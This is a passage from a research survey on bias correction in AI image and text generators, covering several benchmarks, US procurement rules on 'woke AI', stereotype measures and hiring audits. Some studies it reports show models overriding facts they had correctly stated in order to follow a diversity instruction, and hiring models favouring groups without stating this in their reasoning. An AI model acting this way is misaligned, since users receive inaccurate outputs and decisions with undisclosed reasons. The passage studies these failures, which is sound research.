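DALL·E 3 also drew more than one surplus group per picture before anyone added an instruction. OpenAI's software may be partly responsible, since users had already noticed it adding ethnicities to their prompts.

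To repair the damage, Wan and colleagues put a fact-finding step in front of the image model:

1. A language model recalls who took part in the event, or reads retrieved Wikipedia passages about it.
2. It writes those facts into the image prompt, next to the diversity instruction.
3. DALL·E 3 draws the picture from the longer prompt.

Retrieved facts raised accuracy on race above that of the plain prompt. For gender, the conditional instruction had lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 69.7%, and retrieval raised it to 79.3%. Asking the language model to think step by step helped with race but hardly at all with gender. In some cases, its output correctly stated that only men had been present, then described how to add women anyway because of the diversity instruction.

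The retrieval result probably overstates somewhat how well the repair works. The repair searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that the team had used to create the correct answers, so it drew on much the same pages. Wikipedia may have no such page for an obscure event in a user's prompt. Even with retrieval, DALL·E 3 was wrong about an average of two of the seven racial groups per picture.

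### Deciding which prompts to correct

DoFaiR contains only historical cases, so a developer could do well on it by never diversifying anything. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, test for both errors with a benchmark called DivBench. It has 60 prompts: 20 that leave gender and race open, 20 with a fixed gender and 20 with a fixed race. They distinguish several reasons why a prompt can fix a group:

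| What fixes the group | Example | Expected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "farmer" | A full range of people |
| The meaning of the word | "actress" | Women |
| An institution's rules | "pope" | Men |
| The historical record | "president of the United States" | Men, so far |

The scores are precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels in the pictures}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels that should appear}}$$

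A model that draws both men and women as popes is *over-diversifying*. One of its two gender labels is wrong, so precision is 50%. If it draws only male farmers, it is *under-diversifying*, and recall is 50% because the label "female" is missing, though precision is still 100%. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt with nine models, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Almost all had high precision and low recall, so they rarely drew a woman as pope but often showed too little variety among farmers. Too little variety was still the more common fault a year after the Gemini incident. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the best recall and F1 score, but it also inserted inappropriate groups more often than the others.

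The team then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest, a version of Fair Diffusion, steered each picture toward a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt. This increased variety but lowered precision, because it randomized gender and race for "pope" just as it did for "CEO".

For the other two, a language model first filled in a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt. It did this several times, and a majority vote determined which traits were open. One method then steered only the open traits, and the other wrote the chosen traits into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt gave the best precision and recall. Steering with the same information came second on precision and had much higher recall than the uncorrected model. On this test, at least, more variety on open prompts didn't require more errors on fixed ones.

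Sixty prompts are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and some of the labels are doubtful. For instance, "olympic medal winner" is listed as having a fixed race. The right answer can also depend on the rest of the prompt. "President of the United States" may have a fixed answer, but adding "in 2060" leaves it open. Recall depends on which groups appear, so a good score doesn't guarantee equal shares.

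Wrongly diversifying a picture attracts much more attention than failing to diversify one. Suppose 1,000 users ask for pictures of people, 50 of their prompts determine which group to show, and the software recognises both kinds of prompt correctly 95% of the time. It will wrongly diversify two or three of those 50 prompts and leave 47 or 48 of the open ones uncorrected. The few wrongly diversified pictures, such as those of popes, can end up in the news, while another picture of a male doctor goes unnoticed. A developer who fears another Gemini incident therefore has a reason to correct too little. OpenAI's test for ahistorical pictures detects wrongful diversification but not the failure to diversify open prompts.

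### Whether facts and fairness must conflict

The results so far might suggest that accuracy and variety always trade off. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove that they do when one answer has to satisfy both. Suppose that a question has *k* possible answers and a model gives the right one with frequency *a*. Variety is greatest when the model spreads its remaining answers evenly over the other *k* − 1 options, so normalised entropy can't exceed

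$$E_{\max} = -\frac{a\log a}{\log k} - \frac{1-a}{\log k}\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

At 90% accuracy, entropy can be at most 0.47 with two options and 0.31 with four. A model that is always right has an entropy of 0, and entropy can reach 1 only when accuracy is no better than guessing.

But a model can treat different kinds of question differently. Huang and colleagues collected 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy, and used each for two kinds of query. *Objective queries* are about which group has the highest or lowest rate, and the model should answer them correctly. *Subjective queries* call for guesses about individuals, such as which of four people is likely to have shoplifted, and the model's answers should favour no group. The limit applies within each kind of query, so a model that can tell them apart could score well on both.

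The language models mostly could, as these scores out of 100 from older models show:

| Model | Accuracy on objective queries | Fairness on subjective queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 97.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 | 97.9 |
| DALL·E 3 | 44.4 | 90.6 |
| SDXL Turbo | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Midjourney | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 36.3 | 61.0 |

Random guessing would score 37.5 for accuracy, so the scores of three of the four image models give no evidence that their images reflect the statistics. But the test suits image models poorly, because their objective prompts asked for a portrait of a person "representing" the highest crime rate or the lowest income, and a portrait of one person isn't a statement about a rate.

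The fairness score is also unsuitable for checking representation. It combines entropy with a measure of whether a model gives the same mix of people for "highest" and "lowest", and a perfect result on either part gives a perfect total. A model that drew only men for every prompt would score 100, because its mix would be the same for both words.

When the prompt stated which racial group had the highest rate, GPT-4o chose a member of that group 49.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Facts added to a prompt can therefore affect judgments about individuals, so developers should add retrieved facts only to prompts that call for them. Huang and colleagues also found that FairFace got race wrong in about a fifth of a hand-labelled sample of generated pictures. In DoFaiR, each misread face could add a surplus group.

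### Recognising when groups should be treated differently

A correction can also teach or instruct a model to ignore real differences between groups. For example, US law has applied the military draft only to men, so a language model that answers "both equally" when asked who could be drafted gets the law wrong.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognise such cases *difference awareness*. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer singles out one group in half of each set and treats the groups alike in the other half. Four sets are descriptive and cover topics such as law, asylum and the make-up of occupations. The other four are normative, meaning that the answers depend on values, as in questions about affirmative action or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

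They use two scores. Let *A* be the number of times the model picks the correct group when a difference matters, *N* the number of such questions, and *F* the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat them alike. Then

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{N} \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+F}$$

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct group whenever a distinction is warranted, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness, because half of its distinctions are unwarranted. Random guessing scores one third on both.

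Of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B did best on two established fairness tests, scoring 0.95 or higher, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. One reason is that the established tests give higher scores to models that treat all groups the same. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 count differences between groups as errors. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so this weakness may not disappear as models improve.

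They also added four debiasing prompts, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every test. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences raised difference awareness, but the models then also treated groups differently where the differences didn't matter. As with the pictures of popes, a single instruction applied to every request pushed answers in the same direction.

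Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, dispute the explanation, arguing that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than deciding what a difference implies. In their method, the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, and then answers the question. This produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons on the four normative sets, with models that included GPT-5.6-Luna from 2026.

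The two steps resemble the context-aware methods in DivBench, where the language model decides whether a trait is open before anyone changes it. But separating the steps doesn't guarantee a good answer. When Zhang and colleagues corrected a model's first decision, the final answer sometimes failed to improve or got worse. On the two strongest models they highlight, including two worked examples in the prompt also worked very well.

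The normative scores also depend on accepting the benchmark's values. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black or White Americans among management analysts, and the benchmark marks "Black Americans" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action could know all the relevant facts and still choose "no additional effort." Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and let users choose the sets that fit their own values. The descriptive sets are much stronger evidence that debiasing prompts can override facts.

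### The US executive order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025 that restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It doesn't name Gemini. The order blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and sets two principles:

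- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

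The order uses "neutral" in a different sense from neutral mitigation. It sets no target distribution, and it counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Read broadly, that phrase could cover reducing the share of men in pictures of the invented occupation from 90% to the workforce's 70%, even though this would make the pictures more accurate. But the order makes an exception for judgments that users can find out about, so a developer who publishes a diversity instruction and its target has a better case than one who hides them.

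The order's best-known example is about pictures, but its requirements apply to models that generate text. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) partly closed this gap on December 11 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies to use the same guidance for image generators "where practicable".

The guidance requires every vendor of a language model to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, and had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, points out that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure.

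Supporters of Trump's executive order on government AI purchases argue that the government shouldn't pay for models that put ideology ahead of truth. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, describes the goal as AI grounded in facts. It quotes the activist Christopher Rufo, who praised the order for excluding systems that "default to black George Washington". The order doesn't restrict what private customers buy.

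DoFaiR supports part of this argument, because diversity instructions made historical pictures less accurate. Wang and colleagues' results on debiasing prompts also support part of it. But anyone who demands accuracy consistently would also have to reject many uncorrected models, such as the one that drew most social workers as men. Removing every correction would bring back those errors.

Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB's policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying too little scrutiny to existing contracts. Contractors, by contrast, worried that the rules were too strict when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed contract terms in June 2026. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes an industry coalition whose members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality"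 when they supply someone else's model. The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the terms.

GSA instead softened the clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the new version drops the ban on building in partisan judgments and most mentions of the two principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

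Reactions were mixed but more favorable than before. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable and welcomes its removal. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could use the phrase to reject views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did.

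The order remained in force in late 2026. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter about the two principles. GSA's clause became mandatory for its new contracts on October 19, with formal rulemaking still to come. A day later, the Pentagon told military buyers in a memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them contract templates they could adapt, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

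## Checking whether changed numbers also remove stereotypes

A correction can reach its target share on the right prompts and still leave stereotypes in place. The occupations that were most male before the correction can still be the most male after it, and the model can use stereotypes to describe the women it now includes.

### More women, but much the same order

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to open a story about a character with a given occupation. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, and software inferred the character's gender from the name. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in five. In every model, men were less than 20% of the characters in the median occupation, compared with 47% in the US workforce.

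That skews toward women by either neutral standard. It counts as overshoot only if the developers were trying to correct a skew toward men, and they haven't published a target.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the result with two other rankings. One came from US labor statistics and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of occupations and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

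$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs in the same order, *D* the number in opposite order and *n* the number of occupations. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Three occupations with invented numbers show how every share can move while the order stays:

| Share of men | Nurse | Lawyer | Carpenter | Tau with people's ratings |
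|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 10% | 60% | 90% | |
| Model before correction | 5% | 70% | 98% | 1 |
| After a shift toward women | 1% | 20% | 60% | 1 |
| Nearly equal shares | 49% | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| After a shift that swaps two occupations | 20% | 10% | 60% | 0.33 |

In the third row, lawyers have gone from mostly men to mostly women, but all three pairs are still in the stereotypical order. The fourth row shows that tau can also be 1 when the differences between occupations are too small to matter, so a developer needs the shares as well as the ranking.

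What a high tau means also depends on the target. A model that matched the workforce perfectly would have a tau of 1 with labor statistics, so a high tau is a success if the target is to match the workforce. If the target is equal shares, occupations should differ only by chance, and a high tau means that the correction has moved the average without removing the association.

Chen and colleagues report tau values of 0.46 to 0.74 for people's ratings and 0.34 to 0.66 for labor statistics. All ten models were closer to the ratings, which the researchers take as a sign that the models follow stereotypes more than reality. The difference was small for GPT-4o, however, with values of 0.57 and 0.54. Ignoring ties, this means 78% of pairs matched the ratings and 77% matched the labor statistics.

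The labor statistics are also coarser than the human ratings. For instance, they combine writers and authors in one category, while people rated the two separately. This could lower the models' agreement with the statistics even if the models followed both sources equally well. The evidence that a gendered ordering of occupations remained is therefore much stronger than the evidence about its source.

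Pictures can show the same pattern. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared 100 pictures per position from each of three generators with data on US hospitals:

| Share of men | US hospitals | Imagen | DALL·E | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 73% | 68% | 100% | 96% |
| Chief financial officer | 65% | 42% | 100% | 84% |
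| Chief medical officer | 86% | 53% | 100% | 91% |
| Chief nursing officer | 9% | 38% | 46% | 7% |
| All four together | 60% | 50% | 87% | 70% |

Imagen's overall share looks perfectly neutral, but it combines a majority of male chief executives with a majority of female chief nurses. Five of the six pairs of positions are in the same order as in real hospitals (tau = 0.67). Still, the gap between the most male and the least male position is 30 points in Imagen's pictures, compared with 76 in the hospitals, so the pictures are less segregated.

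A count of lopsided occupations, like the 35 and five in the story study, means little without a threshold for how large the imbalance must be. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports that, after a correction, GPT-4 Turbo over-represented women in 68% of occupations and men in none. But that figure includes any excess, however small, and the average gap between the genders was only about 2%.

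Newer models do not generate more women than men in every task. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, researchers had two OpenAI models invent 250 patients each. Men made up 65% of GPT-3.5's patients and 93% of a GPT-4 model's, compared with 49% of the UK population.

### Did alignment training cause the shift?

Chen and colleagues suggest that *alignment training* produced the extra female characters. After a model has learned to predict text, this training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. As evidence, they report that 82% of characters were men when they gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such training became common.

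That comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and older than GPT-4o and was trained on different text. Any of those differences could have changed the characters' gender.

A better test follows one model through its training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the training data and a saved version from each stage. They gave short profiles that stated an occupation and education but no gender to four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, and collected 9,600 stories about 15 occupations.

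The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted throughout training, even as the odds of a female character rose. Those odds were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after direct preference optimization, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. If the base model made 60% of the characters in an occupation women, these ratios would raise the share to 78%, 81% and 82%.

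Most of this increase comes at the first step, where the prompt also changed. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the beginning of a first-person text to continue, while the later versions were told to write a story. That change may account for part of the 2.31. The three later versions had the same prompt, and between the first and last of them the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36.

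The base model also overrepresented women before any alignment training. In a preliminary test, its share of women was higher than in US labor statistics for nearly all of 84 occupations. The example answers used in the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they mainly paired most of the 15 occupations with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the surplus of female words is too small to explain the shift.

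Alignment training probably increased the share of women in this model, but that doesn't show that anyone intended it to reduce bias. The rise during the last stage suggests the increase was unintended, because that stage rewards checkable answers, and developers would be unlikely to use it to correct gender shares.

A second study, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), measured how much expertise models associated with different demographic groups, comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The results were similarly mixed, as the training generally raised the scores but hardly changed the order of the groups.

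### How the added women are described

Counting the women a model generates doesn't show whether it describes them the way it describes men. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined both the number of women and how they were described in generated biographies and character sketches for 63 occupations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B all generated a higher share of women, on average, than the workforce contains, and the two newer models generated a higher share than GPT-3.5.

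To compare the wording, the team worked in four steps for each occupation:

1. The model writes about people whose gender the prompt leaves open, and software sorts the texts by their pronouns and titles.
2. A statistical test finds the words that are unusually common for women and those that are unusually common for men.
3. The same test finds such words in texts for which the prompt did state a gender.
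4. Software measures how close in meaning the words from the open prompts are to the words from the gendered prompts.

Let *C* be a list of words from the open prompts, and let $T_w$ and $T_m$ be the lists from the prompts for women and men. The average distance from *C* to another list *T* is

$$A(C,T) = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of words on *C* and $d_i$ is the distance in meaning from the *i*-th of them to its nearest neighbour on *T*. The Subset Representational Bias Score is then

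$$\text{score}(C) = A(C,T_w) - A(C,T_m)$$

A negative score means the words are closer to the model's descriptions of stated women, and a positive score means they are closer to its descriptions of stated men. If the words for female engineers had an average distance of 0.4 from the women's list and 0.6 from the men's list, the score would be −0.2.

Words used for women had a negative score and words used for men a positive score in every model and occupation that Mickel and colleagues could test. For engineers, GPT-4o mini's distinctive words included "empowered" and "young" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men. Across occupations, words about empathy, yoga, inspiration, diversity and advocacy were more common for women, and words about sports were more common for men. GPT-4o mini included more women than GPT-3.5, but its wording also matched the gendered descriptions more closely.

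The score has several limits. Its lists contain only words that already differ between the genders, so it measures the direction of the differences but not how much of the text differs. Two nearly identical sets of biographies could get a large score from a handful of words. The score also compares words without their context. The team left out the most imbalanced occupations, those in which either gender made up less than 10% of the texts. Non-binary characters were too rare to include.

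A score also doesn't measure whether a difference is harmful. Mickel and colleagues object to the frequent mention of women's awards because it presents success as a matter of individual effort and leaves out unfair institutions. Someone else could reasonably see an award-winning female engineer as a good counter-stereotypical example. The words about empathy are a clearer case of harm because they fit a familiar stereotype.

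Other studies found smaller or less consistent differences. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* found no significant difference in length or broad measures of language between letters for men and women applying to train as orthopaedic surgeons. The letters did differ in some narrower categories, including words about helping others, but it is unclear whether readers would notice.

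Gadhia and colleagues found that when the profile stated a gender, alignment training made stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the gain was 0.27 after the first training stage and not significant after the later ones. The gap between men and women largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself, so tests that state a gender may exaggerate the gap on open prompts.

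Age can differ too, even when a researcher fixes the number of men and women. Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 17,280 résumés for female names and as many for male names, across the same 54 occupations. The women were 1.6 years younger on average, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the model chose the names and genders itself, the men were still 1.3 years older.

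These gaps were modest, but they affected the next task, in which the researchers had the same model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older men received the highest scores, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Averaging the scores by gender alone would obscure this difference between age groups. In *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (Reese, 2025), Guilbeault says that filters for stereotypical content are too simple to catch such combinations of age and gender.

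### Objects and roles in pictures

A picture can also stereotype a person through their surroundings. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) gave an early example, in which an American man's car was shiny and new while the cars of men of other nationalities were broken. It printed two random pictures per prompt, which is too few to measure the problem.

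*Association of Objects May Engender Stereotypes* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of stereotypes in how people are paired with objects. For example, a set might have 50 pictures of Black people with a house and 50 of white people with a house, with the house run-down in 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the second. The groups appear equally often, so every measure of representation gives a perfect result. But 80% of the people with run-down houses are Black and 20% are white, a gap of 60 points, and the gap is equally large in the other direction for good houses.

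Their score is the largest such gap between any two groups, averaged over the traits and objects. It would be 0.6 in this example, and 0 if the condition of the house did not vary with race.

Zhou and colleagues trained one network to predict which stereotypes a prompt will trigger and another to turn that prediction into constraints, which the software adds to the prompt's internal representation. On prompts that combined several objects and traits, the five models they tested originally scored between 0.47 (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and 0.81 (Stable Cascade). With the constraints added, all five scored between 0.15 and 0.17. The pictures matched their prompts about as well as before, but their quality fell slightly by an automated measure.

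The paper lists six earlier methods, including the distribution-matching training by Shen and colleagues, as unable to address this kind of link. It gives no scores for them on these prompts, so readers can't see how far they fell short. The results also come from only ten prompts of each kind.

People can also have unequal roles within a picture. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) had ChatGPT write short scenes, without demographic details, about pastors, rappers, judges and poets, and then had DALL·E 3 draw them. Women appeared in the background of 60 of the 80 pictures but were the main subject of only four. All 20 judges and 20 pastors were white men.

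The study is small, one person labelled the pictures, and Ferreira chose occupations in which an older model had shown large biases. But it does show a gap in common measures. A developer who counted the pictures that include a woman would get at least 75%. OpenAI's finding that every group prompt produced more than one gender has the same limitation, because it doesn't show who was leading the meeting and who was watching.

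### Leaving gender out

A text model can avoid choosing between men and women by leaving gender out, for example by writing "it" or repeating "the bear". This differs from neutral mitigation, which sets each group's share. Whether leaving gender out avoids stereotypes depends on which characters lose their gender.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, examined this with talking animals, whose gender is easy to leave open. They asked six language models to continue a line in which an animal says "I must go to the river" or names another place. The models wrote 23,800 stories across seven animals, four places and several randomness settings. The researchers used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal.

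An earlier survey had given 1,327 people almost the same task, which allows a comparison:

| Gender of the animal | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| Female | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Ungendered | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| Female share of the gendered animals | 5% | 25% |

The models left gender out somewhat more often than people did, but the share of male animals was almost the same, so the extra ungendered animals took the place of female ones. If the models had split their gendered animals evenly between male and female, about 21% of all the animals would have been female.

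The two groups of stories aren't perfectly matched. People completed only the line about the river, and they were volunteers recruited by an online magazine. The difference in female characters is probably too large for these mismatches to explain.

The models also varied widely. GPT-5.1 made 65% of the animals male, while OLMo 3 made 12% male and left 85% ungendered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female characters, at 3.8%. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), birds were ungendered 96% of the time, and cats, the animals most often written as female, were female in only 7% of stories.

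Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. The experiment compared finished models, so it couldn't show whether the neutral wording came from deliberate training or was learned from ordinary text. A test should report the share of ungendered answers alongside the gender split among the rest, as with pictures labelled "neither".

OLMo 3 leaned toward women when it invented workers but produced hardly any female animals. A correction tested only on occupation stories may therefore have no effect on bedtime stories about animals.

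### Hiring audits

When a model screens job applicants, bias can affect real people. An audit can give the model two résumés that differ only in the name or stated group, and the neutral result is the same decision for both. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models and about 6,000 US job postings. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

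GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, output "yes" for candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with typically Black names. It also favoured men by 1.92 points. No later model significantly favoured white candidates or men. Most favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

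Gao and colleagues attribute this pattern to alignment, which they think first reversed the old bias and then brought models closer to neutral. The dates fit this explanation, but only one model represents the earlier period, and the models differ in size, data and developer as well as in alignment training. Gao and colleagues also point out that favouring either group violates the requirement of equal treatment.

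*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) comes closest to a causal test. In the study, 29 models chose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, and each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Models with alignment training chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

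For ten of these models, they could compare the aligned version with its base model:

| What influenced the choice | Increase after alignment training |
|---|---|
| Advantage for women | 396% |
| Advantage for Black candidates | 413% |
| Penalty for disabled candidates | 152% |
| Weight on each qualification | 235–352% |

The last row affects how to interpret the others, because the base models gave almost no weight to qualifications. Their choices were therefore close to random, and no trait could matter much. Alignment training multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5 and the advantage for women by about five. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantage for women grew by roughly 10 to 50% and the disability penalty shrank.

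This is good evidence that alignment training as a whole changed the decisions, but that training teaches many things besides avoiding bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a clue to the cause in OLMo 3's safety training data, where conversations arguing for equal standing were 34% less common for disabled people than for women or men as a group, and 40% less common than for racial groups. The groups defended more often in these conversations were also the ones that gained. This is a correlation across three traits in one model family, so it can't establish that the conversations caused the preferences.

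A model's written reasoning may not show these preferences. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that changed a model's decision without the model citing them as a reason. In their hiring test on seven models, every such gender effect favoured women and every such race effect favoured Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 points. This isn't a complete count, because the method discards any effect a model mentions often. Several of the effects come from different ways of signalling the same trait, such as changing a pronoun or a first name.

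Findings from other audits are more consistent for women than for race. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, found that all 22 models tested favored candidates with female names. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers report that their own experiment found an advantage for women but a disadvantage for Black men. Separate averages for gender and race could miss that combination.

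By contrast, eWeek reported that Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi, using 332,044 Indian job advertisements, found that most of the mid-sized open models they tested favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with male and female names to a résumé without a name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had either a male or a female name, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher in both cases. A test that compared only men with women could miss such effects.

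None of these audits isolates bias mitigation as the cause. Researchers could test for it by training two copies of one base model on the same data, except that one copy's data would omit the examples about discrimination and equality, and then giving both copies the same résumés and prompts. If only the copy trained with those examples favoured women, mitigation would be the likely explanation.

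## Checking what the outputs do to people's stereotypes

In a hiring audit, the model makes the decision, but more often a person reads the model's text or looks at its pictures and forms their own opinion. Supporters of a counter-stereotypical target expect counter-stereotypical outputs to weaken people's stereotypes, while supporters of equal shares expect balanced outputs at least not to strengthen them. Researchers can test both expectations by showing people different outputs and comparing their judgments, but few experiments compare the two approaches directly.

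### Advice that reinforces, challenges or avoids a stereotype

The closest comparison uses text. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments on first impressions with 782 people in total. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They looked at 24 faces, half of them men's and half women's, and chose the traits that best fitted each person from a short list.
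2. They did the same with 24 new faces, this time with advice that they believed came from an AI.
3. The researchers scored every chosen trait from 1 (strongly associated with women) to 5 (strongly associated with men), using ratings from an earlier study.

A participant's bias is the difference between the average scores for men's and women's faces:

$$\text{bias} = \bar{s}_{\text{men}} - \bar{s}_{\text{women}}$$

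In the first two experiments, the advice consisted of two highlighted traits out of six. Reinforcing advice highlighted male-typical traits for men and female-typical traits for women, and challenging advice did the opposite. In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of about 30 words from three traits the researchers supplied, and a third group received descriptions based on neutral traits.

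Without advice, every group leaned toward the stereotype. Reinforcing advice increased that bias in all four experiments. Challenging advice reversed it, so participants chose more male-typical traits for women than for men. For a developer who wants unbiased impressions, this is an overcorrection in users' judgments rather than in the model's outputs. Even weaker advice, which combined one challenging trait with one neutral trait, reversed the bias in the first experiment.

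The two kinds of advice did not carry over equally well. Allan and colleagues divided the participants' bias under advice by the bias in the advice itself, so 1 would mean that participants followed it completely:

| Experiment | People | Form of the advice | Reinforcing | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Highlighted traits | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 191 | Highlighted traits | 0.46 | 0.29 |
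| 3 | 192 | Description that mostly repeats the traits | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 196 | Description in GPT-3.5's own words | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The gap was significant in the first two experiments but not in the last two. Written descriptions seem to have helped the challenging advice in particular, since its score rose significantly between the second and third experiments while the score for reinforcing advice barely changed. That comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the two experiments drew participants from different recruitment panels.

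The gap in the second experiment may also be weaker evidence about persuasion than it seems, because the score uses the participants' final bias, not how far they moved, and they all started on the stereotypical side. Suppose the advice has a bias of 2 points in either direction, and people start with a bias of 0.17. If both kinds of advice move them by 0.75 points, they end at 0.92 toward the stereotype or 0.58 against it. Dividing by 2 gives 0.46 and 0.29, exactly the scores in the table, so equally persuasive advice could produce this gap.

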